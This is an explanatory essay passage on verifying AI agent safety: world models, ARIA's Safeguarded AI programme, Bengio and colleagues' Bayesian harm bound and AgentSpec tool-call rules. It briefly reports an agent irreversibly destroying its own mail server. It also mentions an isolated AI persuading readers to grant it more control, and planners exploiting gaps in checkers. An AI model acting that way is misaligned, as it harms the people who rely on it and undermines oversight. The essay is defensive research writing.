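On these scales, a PDDL3 constraint is a level 3 specification, a proof that every accepted plan satisfies it is level 9 on the verifier scale, and a neural world model is level 1. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but the verifier's level does not indicate whether the world model is correct.

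The definition therefore also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and accepting a plan only if it is safe under all of them. The difficulty is choosing the set, as it was in the example of the other user who might blank the tape.

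Model errors add up over a plan here, as they do with neural world models. According to a footnote in the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof of safety for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But nobody has a good way to measure ε for an open-ended planner, because the data lacks the situations that matter most.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because such an AI would only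 need to predict what affects its own success, whereas a safety proof needs a model of everything that could harm people, in a form that people can audit.

Physical harm is hard to verify even with perfect knowledge of physics. As the paper notes, a molecule's toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can derive from physical laws. Social harm is also hard to define. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Proving the weaker claim that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a planner optimises against it, which brings back the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy.

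Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal specification, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is easier to say that a car must not hit anyone than to define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. Their most practical examples concern devices, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Their example of an AI that diagnoses diseases requires modeling the human body and its illnesses, which is a far larger task.

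### ARIA's programme in 2026

The main attempt to put this proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it in 2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

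ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were likely to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. Its web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The programme ends in late 2027.

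These decisions were a response to fast AI progress and politics, so they are not evidence that verifying physical systems is impossible. But the gatekeeper remains untested in the settings it was meant for. Software is also much closer to a closed domain than physical systems are, because a programming language can have an exact definition of what each instruction does. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids and medical devices, and expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check.

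ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active theoretical project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, which is directly relevant to trajectory constraints. In the simplest case, such a certificate is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and has an expected value that never rises as the system runs. If its value is 0.02 at the start, the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most 2%. For an `always` constraint, this bounds the risk for the whole run without adding up the risks of individual steps. The bound still depends on the model used to calculate the expected values.

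### A bound over all plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verifier that keeps many hypotheses about the world instead of needing a single correct model. It updates their probabilities as data arrive and judges each proposed action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the verifier ranks them from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set I(α), and let i* be the true hypothesis, with probability P(i*) before any data. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

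P(harm | i*, data, action) ≤ max P(harm | i, data, action) over all i in I(α),

for every action and at every time.

Suppose an agent wants to archive the thesis and delete it without reading the tape back. There are three hypotheses about the tape drive:

- A: a backup fails 1% of the time (initial probability 70%).
- B: a backup fails 20% of the time (20%).
- C: a backup fails 60% of the time (10%).

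The user wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, so δ is 5%. Any of the hypotheses could be true, and the smallest initial probability is 10%, so α must be below 5% × 10% = 0.5%. This example uses α = 0.4%. The agent first makes some test backups, all of which succeed.

| Successful tests | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average predicted risk | Hypotheses kept | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
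| 0 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 10.7% | A, B, C | 60% |
| 5 | 90.9%, 8.9%, 0.1% | 2.8% | A, B | 20% |
| 25 | 99.9%, 0.1%, almost 0% | 1.0% | A | 1% |

If the user accepts a risk of 5%, a verifier that used the average would allow the deletion after five tests. The cautious verifier blocks it because hypothesis B is still plausible. Even if B is true, there is a 0.9% chance that the drive will pass 21 tests in a row, which would wrongly lower the bound to 1%. The 5% allowance covers such errors.

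The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never rises as data arrive. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δP(i*). Because this bound exceeds α, the true hypothesis stays in the set, and the maximum risk over the set is at least the true risk.

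Unlike the calibrated margins for neural world models, this result covers all times at once and does not require new data to resemble old data. But the risk the user accepts for each action still adds up.

The crucial assumption is that the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose every tape is readable at first but decays within a month, and the list omits this possibility. The drive then passes every test and the bound falls to 1%, even though the thesis is certain to be lost. A longer list makes such an omission less likely, but it also lowers the initial probability of each hypothesis, so α has to shrink accordingly. The verifier then keeps more far-fetched hypotheses and blocks more harmless actions.

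This trade-off appeared in an experiment by Bengio and colleagues. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the run if a reward exceeded a certain level. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.005%. When α was close to zero, the verifier rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as using the average risk, but the theorem provides little or no guarantee at those values.

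Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among the open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. Calculating the probabilities exactly is also infeasible for realistic sets of hypotheses. A neural network could estimate them, but its errors would require a separate margin, and a planner that searches for low predicted risk may favour actions whose risk the network underestimates.

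The meaning of "harm" is uncertain as well. One hypothesis may be that the data show whether harm occurred, and another that they show whether a device recorded harm. Both make the same predictions while the device works, so no amount of data collected during that time favours either. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both and applies the more cautious one. If tampering with the device is also harmful under the hypothesis about real harm, the verifier can block the first attempt at it. The method therefore handles ambiguous concepts better than de Blanc's translation, which settles on a single map, but it works only if somebody has included the right interpretation on the list.

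### Rules on a fixed list of tool calls

Developers can also leave a planner's concepts open and limit what it can do. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) discusses an isolated AI that can only answer questions. Even perfect isolation leaves a risk, because the answers affect readers and might persuade them to give the AI more control. One of the paper's designs therefore restricts the AI to a short list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Arbital similarly concludes that an AI should choose among strategies people have approved, rather than among all those they have not forbidden.

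Agents built on language models often have an interface that suits this approach. They act through tool calls, such as `archive(f)` or `delete(f)`, and a separate program can check each call before carrying it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. The backup rule could look like this:

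```
rule @keep_a_copy
trigger delete
check
    !archived_before
enforce
    stop
end
```

A rule can also ask the user to confirm the call, have a language model reconsider it, or carry out some other action.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators like those of PDDL3, so a rule about the order of calls needs a predicate that keeps track of earlier calls. Here, `archived_before` is true if an earlier call archived the same file. One bit of memory per file is enough, just as one monitoring atom is enough for `sometime-before` in a compiled planning problem. A rule that only blocks calls can enforce only safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so it cannot make an agent protect the marks again after exposing them. To ensure that, a rule triggered by the end of the task has to make the missing call itself.

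Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, household robots and self-driving cars. It prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in the robot tasks and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios, with delays of milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, did less well. In the robot tasks, 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

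The guarantee for such rules has a short proof. If every action of the agent passes through the checker and the checker works correctly, a call goes through only if the record of calls, including the new one, still obeys the rule, so the complete record obeys it too. The proof needs no world model and holds whatever concepts the agent uses. The names of the calls belong to the interface, so the rule stays well defined when the agent's concepts change. The assumption that nothing bypasses the checker is a claim about software, the kind of claim formal verification handles best. Containing AI agents is among the aims of ARIA's cybersecurity projects.

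But the guarantee covers only the record of actions, so the user could still lose the thesis. A record of `archive(thesis)` followed by `delete(thesis)` obeys the backup rule even if the tape was full or another user blanks the tape the next day. Ruling out these outcomes still requires the premises about the initial state, effects and outside changes.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server when it had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. It could have asked that person to change a password. It did not realise that its owner would also lose the use of the server. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged. The ramification problem is a closer match, since the agent missed an indirect effect. A rule requiring confirmation before deleting a server would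 have given the owner a chance to object, but the record of calls would not have shown who depended on the server.

The length of the list also matters less than what the calls can do. AgentSpec treats running Python code as a single event, but the code can be any program. The checker then has to assess the program's text, for example by looking for destructive commands, which again requires predicting effects in an open domain. Sending an email poses a similar problem because its effects depend on the message's content and who reads it.

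Developers can narrow this gap by changing the tools. If `delete(f)` only moves a file to storage that the agent cannot erase, and the system keeps it there for a month, a mistaken deletion can be reversed during that month even if the agent and the rule's author are both wrong and the tape drive fails. Whether the file still exists then depends on one small program, which people can verify without modelling the rest of the world. Redesigning a tool cannot make a message reversible once somebody has read it.
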